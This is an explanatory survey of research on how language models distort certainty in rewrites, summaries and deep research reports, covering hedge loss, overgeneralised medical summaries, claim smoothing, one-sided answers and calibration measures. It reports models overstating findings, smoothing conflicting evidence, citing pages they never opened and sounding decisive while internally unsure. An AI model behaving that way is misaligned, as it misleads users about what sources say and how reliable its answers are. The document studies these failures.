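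This edit removes a hedge, adds a condition and changes the proposition. A count of missing hedges would record only the first. However, the researchers chose the example to illustrate large changes, and their main results don't include a count of hedges. They also gave the models a human expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged changes beyond grammar.

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Those who relied on it heavily wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often than those without access. A neutral essay may still be unhedged, since a writer can state firmly that the evidence is mixed. Participants also chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

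An author may also have a reason to accept a rewrite that overstates their claims. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models reviewed rewritten versions of 504 research papers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models. Adding boosters to the tentative versions also lowered their scores, so the models did not simply reward confidence. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats in press releases deterred journalists.

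*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites Yao and colleagues, who found that hedges became less common over time in scientific writing, one kind of human text that models rewrite.

### Asking for the same certainty

To reduce distortion, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

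The first two instructions reduced distortion, but inflation still outweighed deflation. The third brought the two roughly into balance. For paraphrases, the full set of instructions cut inflation from 26.7% to 19.4%, but deflation only from 23.9% to 20.7%. The average change in certainty would make the problem look nearly solved, even though about 40% of these sentences were still firmer or weaker than their sources.

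The researchers suggest showing the model examples of faithful rewrites, having a second model reject unfaithful ones, or training models to preserve the original text's level of certainty. They did not test these methods.

A person can also correct the text. Ambient documentation tools listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of such drafts with the final notes. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained a hedge where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all their hedges. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

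The study doesn't show that clinicians were restoring doubt that the software had removed. The researchers did not compare the drafts with the conversations they came from, so the missing hedges may never have been spoken. The clinicians' wording contained 49% more hedges than the text it replaced, but also about 43% more words, so the number of hedges per word hardly changed. The study also counted "or" and "if" as hedges, though they often express no doubt about a diagnosis.

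The direction of the substitutions is better evidence. Where clinicians changed the hedging in a reworded passage, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. They could correct, or at least adjust, the drafts because they had been at the consultation.

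## Many sources reduced to one firm conclusion

A summary can mislead readers even if it names every speaker correctly and keeps every "may". Here are three invented reports on a nasal spray for hay fever.

> Trial A: The spray reduced symptoms in these patients, all of them adults allergic to grass pollen.
>
> Trial B: In children, the spray worked no better than salt water.
>
> Trial C: Adults who used the spray had fewer symptoms after two weeks, but not after six.

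Suppose a user asks whether the spray works, and a model gives this answer, with links to trials A and C.

> The spray reduces hay fever symptoms.

The answer omits the conditions under which the spray worked, so a parent who read it would not learn that the spray failed in children. The answer does not misquote anyone. The reports contained no hedges to drop, and both linked pages describe patients who got better.

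Leaving out the conditions is scope expansion, which can happen even with one document. Two small edits turn trial A's "reduced symptoms in these patients" into "reduces symptoms". Cutting "in these patients" removes the group the researchers studied, and changing "reduced" to "reduces" turns a record of one trial into a general claim about the spray. A hedge doesn't undo either edit, because "The spray may reduce symptoms" still covers everyone with hay fever.

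Smoothing is leaving out the disagreement among several documents. It often occurs together with dropping the conditions on a finding. For example, "the spray helped adults" and "the spray did not help children" are compatible, but without the conditions they become "it works" and "it doesn't", and a writer who wants one verdict has to drop one of them. A faithful answer is only slightly longer: "The spray helped adults for about two weeks, but it didn't help children."

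### Scope expansion in summaries of research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2025), Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models broaden scientific findings. They gave ten models 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and collected 4,300 summaries. They also collected 600 summaries of 100 full-length medical articles, for a total of 4,900.

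Two people then checked the results reported in each original and each summary for three kinds of broad statement.

| Kind of statement | In the original | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: a claim about a whole category, with no "some", "most" or number | Among patients having a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
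| Present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase them |
| Advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients | These patients should consider the diet |

A generic such as "Children like sweets" tolerates exceptions, so a reader can't tell whether it means some, most or all children.

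A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one of these statements. A third person, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the other two coders (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

One trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary leaves out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and adds the word "safe", which the trial's conclusion did not include.

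Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% were generalised. The table gives the rates for the models' summaries of the same abstracts, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
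| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |

LLaMA 3.3 did worst, and the Claude models did best as a group. Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models broadened conclusions significantly and that no Claude model did. This exaggerates the gap, because only one percentage point separates ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not.

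Asking for accuracy made generalised summaries more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The researchers compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test the idea. But in Belem and colleagues' rewriting experiments, asking models to preserve the meaning and not hallucinate reduced changes in certainty. The two studies used different models and measured different errors, so users can't assume that a general request for accuracy will help.

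The studies also differ on the effect of reducing randomness in a model's word choice. When Peters and Chin-Yee set the models to choose the most probable words, the odds of a generalised summary fell by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same kind of setting made certainty distortion somewhat worse.

The medical articles all had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. In the best-known result, the odds that a summary was generalised were nearly five times as high for the models as for these experts (odds ratio 4.85, confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the share of summaries that were generalised divided by the share that were not. If half of the experts' summaries had been generalised, for example, then 83% of the models' would have been.

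That figure also averages very different models. The paper's regression results imply that the odds were about 2 times the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. Claude and LLaMA weren't part of this comparison. The experts were probably a demanding benchmark, because they had less reason to exaggerate than the university press officers whose releases Sumner and colleagues studied.

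The rates measure departures from the source, which are not always errors. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader statements, and 54% of all the original abstracts already contained one. The present tense is often right for a well-established finding. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial needs to know what that trial found, and can't tell from the summary that its conclusion is broader.

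Newer models have since replaced all ten. Within the study, ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 3.3 did worse than LLaMA 2, but we can't infer from those comparisons how current models behave. The preference for generics may have outlasted the older models. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not. But a stated preference is weaker evidence than a set of summaries.

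### What counts as smoothing

A summary of one abstract has one source to misrepresent. A deep research agent's report may combine dozens. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim in such a report smoothed if it meets three conditions:

- It is a conclusion based on several pieces of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
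- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The second condition separates smoothing from invention. The answer about the nasal spray meets all three, because trials A and C partly support it.

The researchers' method, SmoothScore, has five steps.

1. A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually between four and eight. It keeps their hedges and conditions but strips phrases such as "according to", so the method can't detect attribution loss.
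2. Two agents read the full text of every document the report cites. One looks for passages that support the conclusion, and the other for passages that contradict or limit it.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
4. A model files each passage under the aspect it concerns.
5. GPT-5 reads the sorted passages and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, according to the smallest change that would make it faithful.

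A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and 2 means it needs an extra caveat. At 3, its scope, strength or main comparison has to change. At 4, the whole conclusion needs narrowing or rebalancing, and at 5 it needs replacing. The researchers call a claim materially smoothed if it scores at least 3 and severely smoothed if it scores at least 4.

In one of their examples, a report favoured generating images piece by piece, as language models generate text, over diffusion, which gradually turns noise into a picture. The first agent found a paper in which a piece-by-piece model beat a diffusion model when people judged the images. The second found a table in the same paper where the piece-by-piece model scored lower on another test. A checker who stopped at the first supporting passage would have approved the claim.

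### Seven systems compared

Singha Roy and colleagues gave seven systems up to 125 research questions from four datasets. The table shows the results for ResearcherBench, the largest dataset, with 65 questions.

| System | Mean score | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
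| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

The best and worst results were similar on the other three datasets. Sol and Luna materially smoothed 23% to 32% of their main conclusions, and Gemini materially smoothed 85% to 92%. So even the best systems overstated about a quarter of the conclusions readers are most likely to remember.

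Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, an average of 39 per report on ResearcherBench compared with 9 for Luna. But the volume of material does not seem to explain the smoothing. No system smoothed noticeably more in the reports where it cited more documents. QUEST, an openly available agent, cited about as few documents as Luna and still materially smoothed more than half of its conclusions.

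The researchers describe three patterns that recurred across systems. One is unsupported composition, in which a report combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. For example, one report stated that three techniques for making large models more efficient would together keep them fast. Each technique had saved computation in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three together, and each can add overhead.

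A report can also extend a finding beyond the cases its sources covered. One report claimed that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning the quirks of their training data). Some image models of this kind had done well with less computation in particular comparisons. But such image models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals, and they can overfit more when data is limited.

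The researchers call the remaining pattern premature closure, meaning the use of final-sounding language such as "definitively proves". For example, a report on training a shared model across several institutions without pooling their data claimed that one method "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their datasets while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the method only partly solves both problems.

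Premature closure is similar to inflation in a single sentence, but it overstates a body of evidence instead of one author's words. Unsupported composition has no single-sentence equivalent, because no source made the combined claim and so there is no original sentence to compare it with.

The wording of a question may encourage smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more of it when users asked which of two methods "appears more promising and why", which invites the model to choose one and defend the choice. They did not measure the effect.

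### How far to trust the scores

To check GPT-5's scoring, two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first annotator for 56% of the claims and came within one point for 93%. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 58% and 96%.

When GPT-5 rated a claim as materially smoothed, the first annotator agreed only 62% of the time. The true rates could therefore be well below those in the table, depending on how many smoothed claims GPT-5 missed.

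Other judges would have given higher rates. On the same claims, Luna's mean score was 1.71 from GPT-5, 2.33 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.88 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.96 from the annotator. All of them ranked Luna ahead of DR Tulu and DR Tulu ahead of Gemini Deep Research, so this order is more reliable than any percentage.

The size of the gaps is more doubtful. GPT-5 scored Luna, which OpenAI also makes, more leniently than the annotator did, and scored the other two systems more harshly. Gemini Deep Research trailed Luna by 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores and by 0.75 in the annotator's.

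### Citing pages without opening them

An agent can't report a limitation it hasn't read. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). The two models opened no pages in about two thirds of their reports. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet may well include a paper's main finding, but the exceptions tend to come later in the text. Onweller and colleagues could not rule out that agents cite pages they never opened, and these two agents routinely did.

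To see whether reading would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, they turned off web search and gave the model the full text of the documents its first report had cited. In some runs, they told the model to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

| What the model was given | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
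|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combination improved results by more than the two separate changes did in total. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model can follow an instruction to be careful only if it is given the evidence.

A model could also lower its score by making vague claims such as "it depends", which would rarely count as smoothed because the definition covers only claims that are too strong. But the reports based on full documents were longer than the originals and contained nearly as many main conclusions, so the models did not improve simply by drawing fewer conclusions.

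The changes affected substance as well as tone. One of the original reports, by either Sonnet 5 or Luna, recommended that a system that keeps learning new tasks should protect its old knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently. The version based on full documents and instructions listed freezing as one of several good methods. The researchers describe the main point as unchanged, but an engineer choosing a method would have received different advice.

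The experiment doesn't show how to get agents to open pages on their own, and supplying every document in full gives models a lot of text to process. Supplying only the passages that SmoothScore's two agents collect may be a more efficient option. When the researchers had models revise their reports with these passages, scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Full documents raised scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points, respectively, but used five to ten times as much text. However, the marking scheme measures overall quality rather than smoothing.

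### One-sided answers to debated questions

Smoothing is easiest to recognise when people openly disagree. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked AI search tools 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement in favour and one against, so a single sentence for the other side was enough to pass.

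In August 2025, the tools' deep-research modes still gave one-sided answers to most of the questions, from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot. For any one tool, at most 20% of answers were both one-sided and written with the highest level of confidence, and none of Copilot's were. An answer can therefore contain many hedges and still not mention that anyone disagrees.

Some of the questions invited one-sided answers. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a tool that lists reasons has done what the user asked. But the user still gets only one side of the debate, and someone who asks the opposite question may get the other side.

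Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, use software to split an answer into small claims and compare each claim with every source document separately. The software labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Many older checks approve a claim if a single document supports it, so they would pass "The spray reduces hay fever symptoms" because trial A supports it.

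Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from web pages that disagreed about contested subjects. On average, 51% to 54% of the claims in each report were in conflict. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share by no more than two percentage points. More detailed rules, including one to attribute information to its source, did no better overall and raised Qwen3's rate from 54% to 56%.

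This seems to contradict the large improvement that Singha Roy and colleagues got from combining documents with instructions. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Suppose a report reads "One designer says endless scrolling keeps readers on a page; another says it wears them out." This describes a dispute fairly, but software that splits it into two claims will find a document that contradicts each, and will count both as conflicts. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the detailed rules failed. If they are right, the score treats describing a claim as endorsing it, and so penalises models for attributing claims properly. The studies also used different models and questions, which may also contribute to the difference.

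### When the sources disagree but the evidence does not

The opposite mistake is to report a dispute whenever two documents differ. Examples from Liu and colleagues show that documents can disagree for reasons unrelated to the state of the evidence.

| Why the sources differ | Example | What a careful summary would do |
|---|---|---|
| They date from different times | Two population figures for Cleveland, Wisconsin | Give the latest figure and its date |
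| One of them is wrong | Altered pages that give false founding years for the University of Warsaw | State the correct year, 1816 |
| They measure different things | The largest American university, with or without online students | Give both answers and the condition for each |
| People hold different views | Whether endless scrolling is good web design | Describe the main views and who holds them |

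Only the last row shows a real difference of opinion. The disagreement in the third row disappears once the summary restores the scope of each claim, as with the adults and children in the spray trials.

The researchers' test set has 1,280 examples of conflict. About half come from collections with deliberately planted false information, and only 28% come from the collection of contested questions. Their software detects conflicts with over 90% accuracy, but for much of the set, a summary that presented "both sides" would create false balance. The DeepTRACE test has a similar weakness, because an answer that firmly rejected a discredited theory would count as one-sided.

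Counting documents doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told models where their sources conflicted and let them answer again. The warnings usually helped, raising accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by one to four percentage points. But one model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned. After the warning, it switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages described chewing as illegal. Such pages may also repeat one another's mistakes, as when Alice's two critics both relied on Eve.

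Singha Roy and colleagues instruct their judge not to treat the number of passages on each side as a sign of consensus, and to weigh how directly each one bears on the claim. They also forbid it to use outside knowledge. This keeps the judge from substituting its own opinions for the sources, but leaves it with little basis for rejecting a false page that is as confident and specific as a true one. The judge could therefore mark a correct, firm conclusion as smoothed.

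Letting a model reject sources based on what it already knows is risky, because the lone dissenting page is sometimes right. Readers can check the model's choice only if the answer mentions the disagreement and gives a reason for resolving it. For the question about Singapore, the model might write, "Several websites say chewing gum is illegal, but the law bans only importing and selling it." This sentence attributes the first claim to the websites and endorses the second, and a link to the law would let readers check which is right.

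## When a model's stated confidence does not match its accuracy

Suppose a user gives a model this invented news article from April 2021.

> The council's engineer said the river bridge may reopen in May.

The model could write that the bridge "may", "will probably" or "will certainly" reopen. The right word depends on whether it should match the engineer's certainty, the model's internal confidence (how strongly the model itself favours the claim) or accuracy (how often claims like this one turn out to be true). Belem and colleagues used the first standard when they measured certainty distortion.

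A model's wording can match its source, its internal confidence or its accuracy, and these can all differ. Suppose a source says that something "may" happen, which readers take to mean a chance of about 40%. The model's internal confidence in the claim is 95%, but only 75% of the claims in which it has that much confidence are true. If readers take "will probably" to mean about 75% and "will certainly" about 95%, then "may" matches only the source, "will probably" only the model's accuracy, and "will certainly" only its internal confidence.

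| Wording | The engineer's "may" | Internal confidence (95%) | Accuracy (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may reopen" | Matches | Too weak | Too weak |
| "will probably reopen" | Too strong | Too weak | Matches |
| "will certainly reopen" | Too strong | Matches | Too strong |

So people who call a model overconfident may be making quite different complaints, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

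### When the source says "may" and the model has reason to be sure

Now suppose the model's training data included dozens of later reports that the bridge reopened on 10 May 2021, and the user asks for a summary of the April article. The model may seem to have to choose between misreporting the engineer and understating what it has good reason to treat as true.

As in the bus-lane example, though, evidence for a claim doesn't change what the speaker said about it. "The engineer said the bridge might reopen in May" is still accurate, and the model can be confident of it because the article is in the prompt. "The bridge reopened in May" is true, but someone who asked for a summary will think the article reported it. If the outcome is useful to the user, the model can add it in a separate sentence, such as "Later reports say it reopened on 10 May." Then, if the model has confused this bridge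 with another, the user won't blame the engineer for the mistake.

The case is harder if the newspaper hedges in its own voice ("The bridge may reopen in May"). A summary that copies the sentence keeps the hedge, but someone reading it years later would think the question was still open. The model needs to say who made the claim and when, as in "In April 2021, the newspaper reported that the bridge might reopen in May."

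If the user instead asks whether the bridge has reopened, the engineer's "may" is only one piece of evidence. The certainty of the answer should then reflect how likely it is to be right.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how well the confidence in a model's wording matches its accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, 70 of them are correct. Here are 100 hypothetical answers, sorted by wording.

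| Wording | Answers | Correct | Confidence the word conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 50 | 40 (80%) | 95% |
| "Probably" | 30 | 21 (70%) | 75% |
| "Possibly" | 20 | 10 (50%) | 40% |

Researchers often summarise such results with the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

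Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. For the invented answers:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.75| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.40| = 0.075 + 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.11

The stated confidence is therefore off by an average of 11 percentage points. This model is overconfident when it writes "certainly" and underconfident when it writes "possibly", but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

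A model can also have a low ECE when its hedges are useless. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but lacks what researchers call discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

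One common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Yona and colleagues report that published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85%. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scored 71% on this measure and got a quarter of its answers wrong. It would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. They argue that models should give doubtful answers with a hedge instead.

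### The numbers behind the words

The ECE of 0.11 depends on the last column of the table, which readers could reasonably fill in differently. A reader who treats "certainly" as everyday emphasis might take it to mean 85%, "probably" 70% and "possibly" 50%, which gives an ECE of 0.025. Another reader might take the same words to mean 100%, 85% and 20%, which gives 0.205, about eight times as high for the same answers.

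The same hedge can convey different probabilities in different contexts. A doctor's "possibly" about a rare cancer may imply a much smaller probability than a friend's "possibly" about coming to dinner. People's use of hedges also varies between languages and cultures.

One response is to give each phrase a range of confidence values instead of a single number, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does. A model wrote 20 sentences containing each phrase, and evaluators scored each sentence's confidence several times, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. But the evaluators appear to have been models, so the ranges may not match how people read the phrases.

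Asking a model for a percentage avoids the translation problem but does not correct the miscalibration. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models reported their confidence alongside written explanations. Their reported confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

### Estimating a model's internal confidence

The usual way to estimate a model's internal confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) collected 20 extra answers to each question and had a second model check whether each one supported the claims in the original answer. For each claim, an extra answer scores 0 if it supports the claim, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the second model can't tell. Confidence in the claim is 1 minus the average score. If 14 answers agree that a bridge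 reopened in May, 4 disagree and 2 leave it unclear, the confidence is 1 − (4 + 1)/20 = 75%.

Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. This definition measures repeatability rather than truth, so a model that repeats a popular myth 20 times out of 20 could correctly describe itself as confident. The researchers call such errors "honest mistakes" and say only better knowledge can fix them. Most users, however, will take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is probably right.

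Other estimates of a model's internal confidence don't always agree. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used three of them on models that write out their reasoning before answering. An estimate based on the probabilities of the model's next words gave DeepSeek-R1-8B an average confidence of 77% and QwQ-32B 69%. One that also used the models' internal activations reversed the order, with 73% for DeepSeek and 81% for QwQ. So whether a model's words match its internal confidence can depend on how researchers define internal confidence.

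### Do the words match the internal confidence?

In 2023, *Navigating the Grey Area* reported that expressions of certainty in a question, such as "I'm sure it's", led models to answer less accurately than expressions of uncertainty did. A year later, Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a score for how well a model's own wording matches its internal confidence, and tested it on proprietary models answering short questions from two datasets.

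*MetaFaith* applied that score to 16 models and 10 datasets. A judge model rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1, and the score for an answer with N claims is:

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The paper's example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." Suppose a model has a confidence of 1.0 in the first claim and 0.9 in the second, and the judge rates their decisiveness as 1.0 and 0.4. The answer scores 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, losing points because "possibly" expresses less confidence in the date than the model has. The researchers averaged scores across ten levels of internal confidence, so that a model couldn't score well just by having high confidence most of the time.

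Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. For answers with one claim, a model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5 if its internal confidence covered the whole scale. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that models often sounded almost fully decisive even when their internal confidence was very low. When the models were asked to express uncertainty, using the best of several prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

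The judge's ratings only roughly match those of human readers. For short hedged answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of the same hedges, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scoring method from 2024 had a correlation of only 0.21.

### Judging models by their own use of the words

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. If it always used "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, users could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency.

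They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. For each marker that appeared at least ten times, they averaged the model's internal confidence across all the sentences that contained it. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker. They then checked whether these averages predicted the model's confidence in new answers, how much the averages varied between markers, and whether the markers stayed in the same order across datasets. The table gives the results for four of the models.

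| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on other datasets | Spread between markers | Consistency of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The errors are average gaps on a scale from 0 to 1. All 13 models had larger errors on other datasets. For instance, if a user had learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on one kind of question, their estimates on another kind would be off by an average of 26 percentage points.

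Spread is the standard deviation of the markers' average confidences divided by their mean. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models, so different hedges often went with similar levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its spread was also tied for the smallest. Its low errors are therefore weak evidence that it chose hedges well, because markers that all mean much the same thing are easy to predict.

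Liu and Cohan argue that a narrow range of internal confidence doesn't explain the narrow spread between the markers' averages, because confidence on each task generally ran from 0 to 1. However, a few extreme answers can make a range wide. If most answers were near the top of the scale, the averages could be close together even if the model chose its words sensibly.

The order of the markers looks more consistent, with most models scoring at least 0.68 out of 1. But much of this consistency comes from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3 1.7B. For many of these models, then, users can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

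### Attempts to improve the match

MetaFaith is also the name of a prompting method. A model writes instructions that describe the answering model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On one set of factual questions, these instructions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Instructions that kept the examples but dropped that description reached about 0.69 and 0.67, so the examples account for at least half of the gain.

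A score of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model could get it by sounding half sure of everything. If its internal confidence were spread evenly across the scale, the average gap for answers with one claim would be 0.25. The score alone can't show whether a model has learned when to hedge or just hedges more. When Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models, the spread between markers shrank in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. That suggests the prompt made the choice of hedge less informative.

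*MetaFaith* also tested three techniques for making confidence match accuracy. Two of them reduced the match between wording and internal confidence, from scores of 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. This supports the paper's argument that matching confidence to accuracy can conflict with matching wording to internal confidence, but the size of the drop is doubtful. For one-claim answers, the lowest possible score is 0.25 if internal confidence covers the whole scale. Lower scores suggest that the confidence estimates were bunched at a few levels, which makes the score unreliable. Later papers use a revised version that averages only over the levels a model reaches.

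Training works better than prompting, according to Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their method has two stages:

1. The model answers questions and gives a confidence score for each sentence. Training rewards it when the scores match the consistency of its answers, and also when the answers are correct. Among the answers with well-matched scores, those for which the model accurately predicted how good the match would be get extra weight.
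2. Another model turns the scores into hedges and rewrites the answer so that it reads naturally.

The table shows the revised score, averaged over ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Full training, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Full training, confidence as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

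With MetaFaith prompts and no training for the task, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. In these tests, the prompts also lowered accuracy from 31% to 28% for Llama and from 55% to 51% for Qwen, whereas the 2025 paper had reported that they largely preserved it.

Full training raised Llama's accuracy to only 41%. Compared with training without the extra weight, it made the model's stated confidence match its internal confidence better, but the internal confidence tracked accuracy less well. Users of such a model would get a more accurate report of its internal confidence, but not necessarily a better guide to which answers to trust.

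It is unclear how much of this applies to models that reason at length. Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which such models expressed their confidence better. Gani and colleagues found that reasoning training didn't improve the match on its own, and that prompts that help other models mostly didn't help reasoning models.

### Hesitation in the wrong places

Language models' essays contain more signs of hesitation than human ones, which is surprising if models hedge too little. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. He distinguished genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "judging by the biopsy results", from "performed" hesitancy, which sounds cautious without identifying what is uncertain or why. His examples of performed hesitancy include calling a subject "deeply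 nuanced" and saying "It depends on how one defines causation."

| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The models performed hesitancy about twice as often as either the human experts or the non-experts, but used genuine markers at a rate between those of the two groups. They left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts.

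This is compatible with the loss of hedges in rewriting, because a text can contain many hedges and still omit the one that matters. Here is an invented summary of the article about the bridge.

> Reopening a bridge is a complex matter with no easy answers. The river bridge will reopen in May.

The first sentence sounds cautious but leaves out the engineer's doubt about the date. This summary would rate as more careful than the article if caution were measured by counting hesitant phrases.

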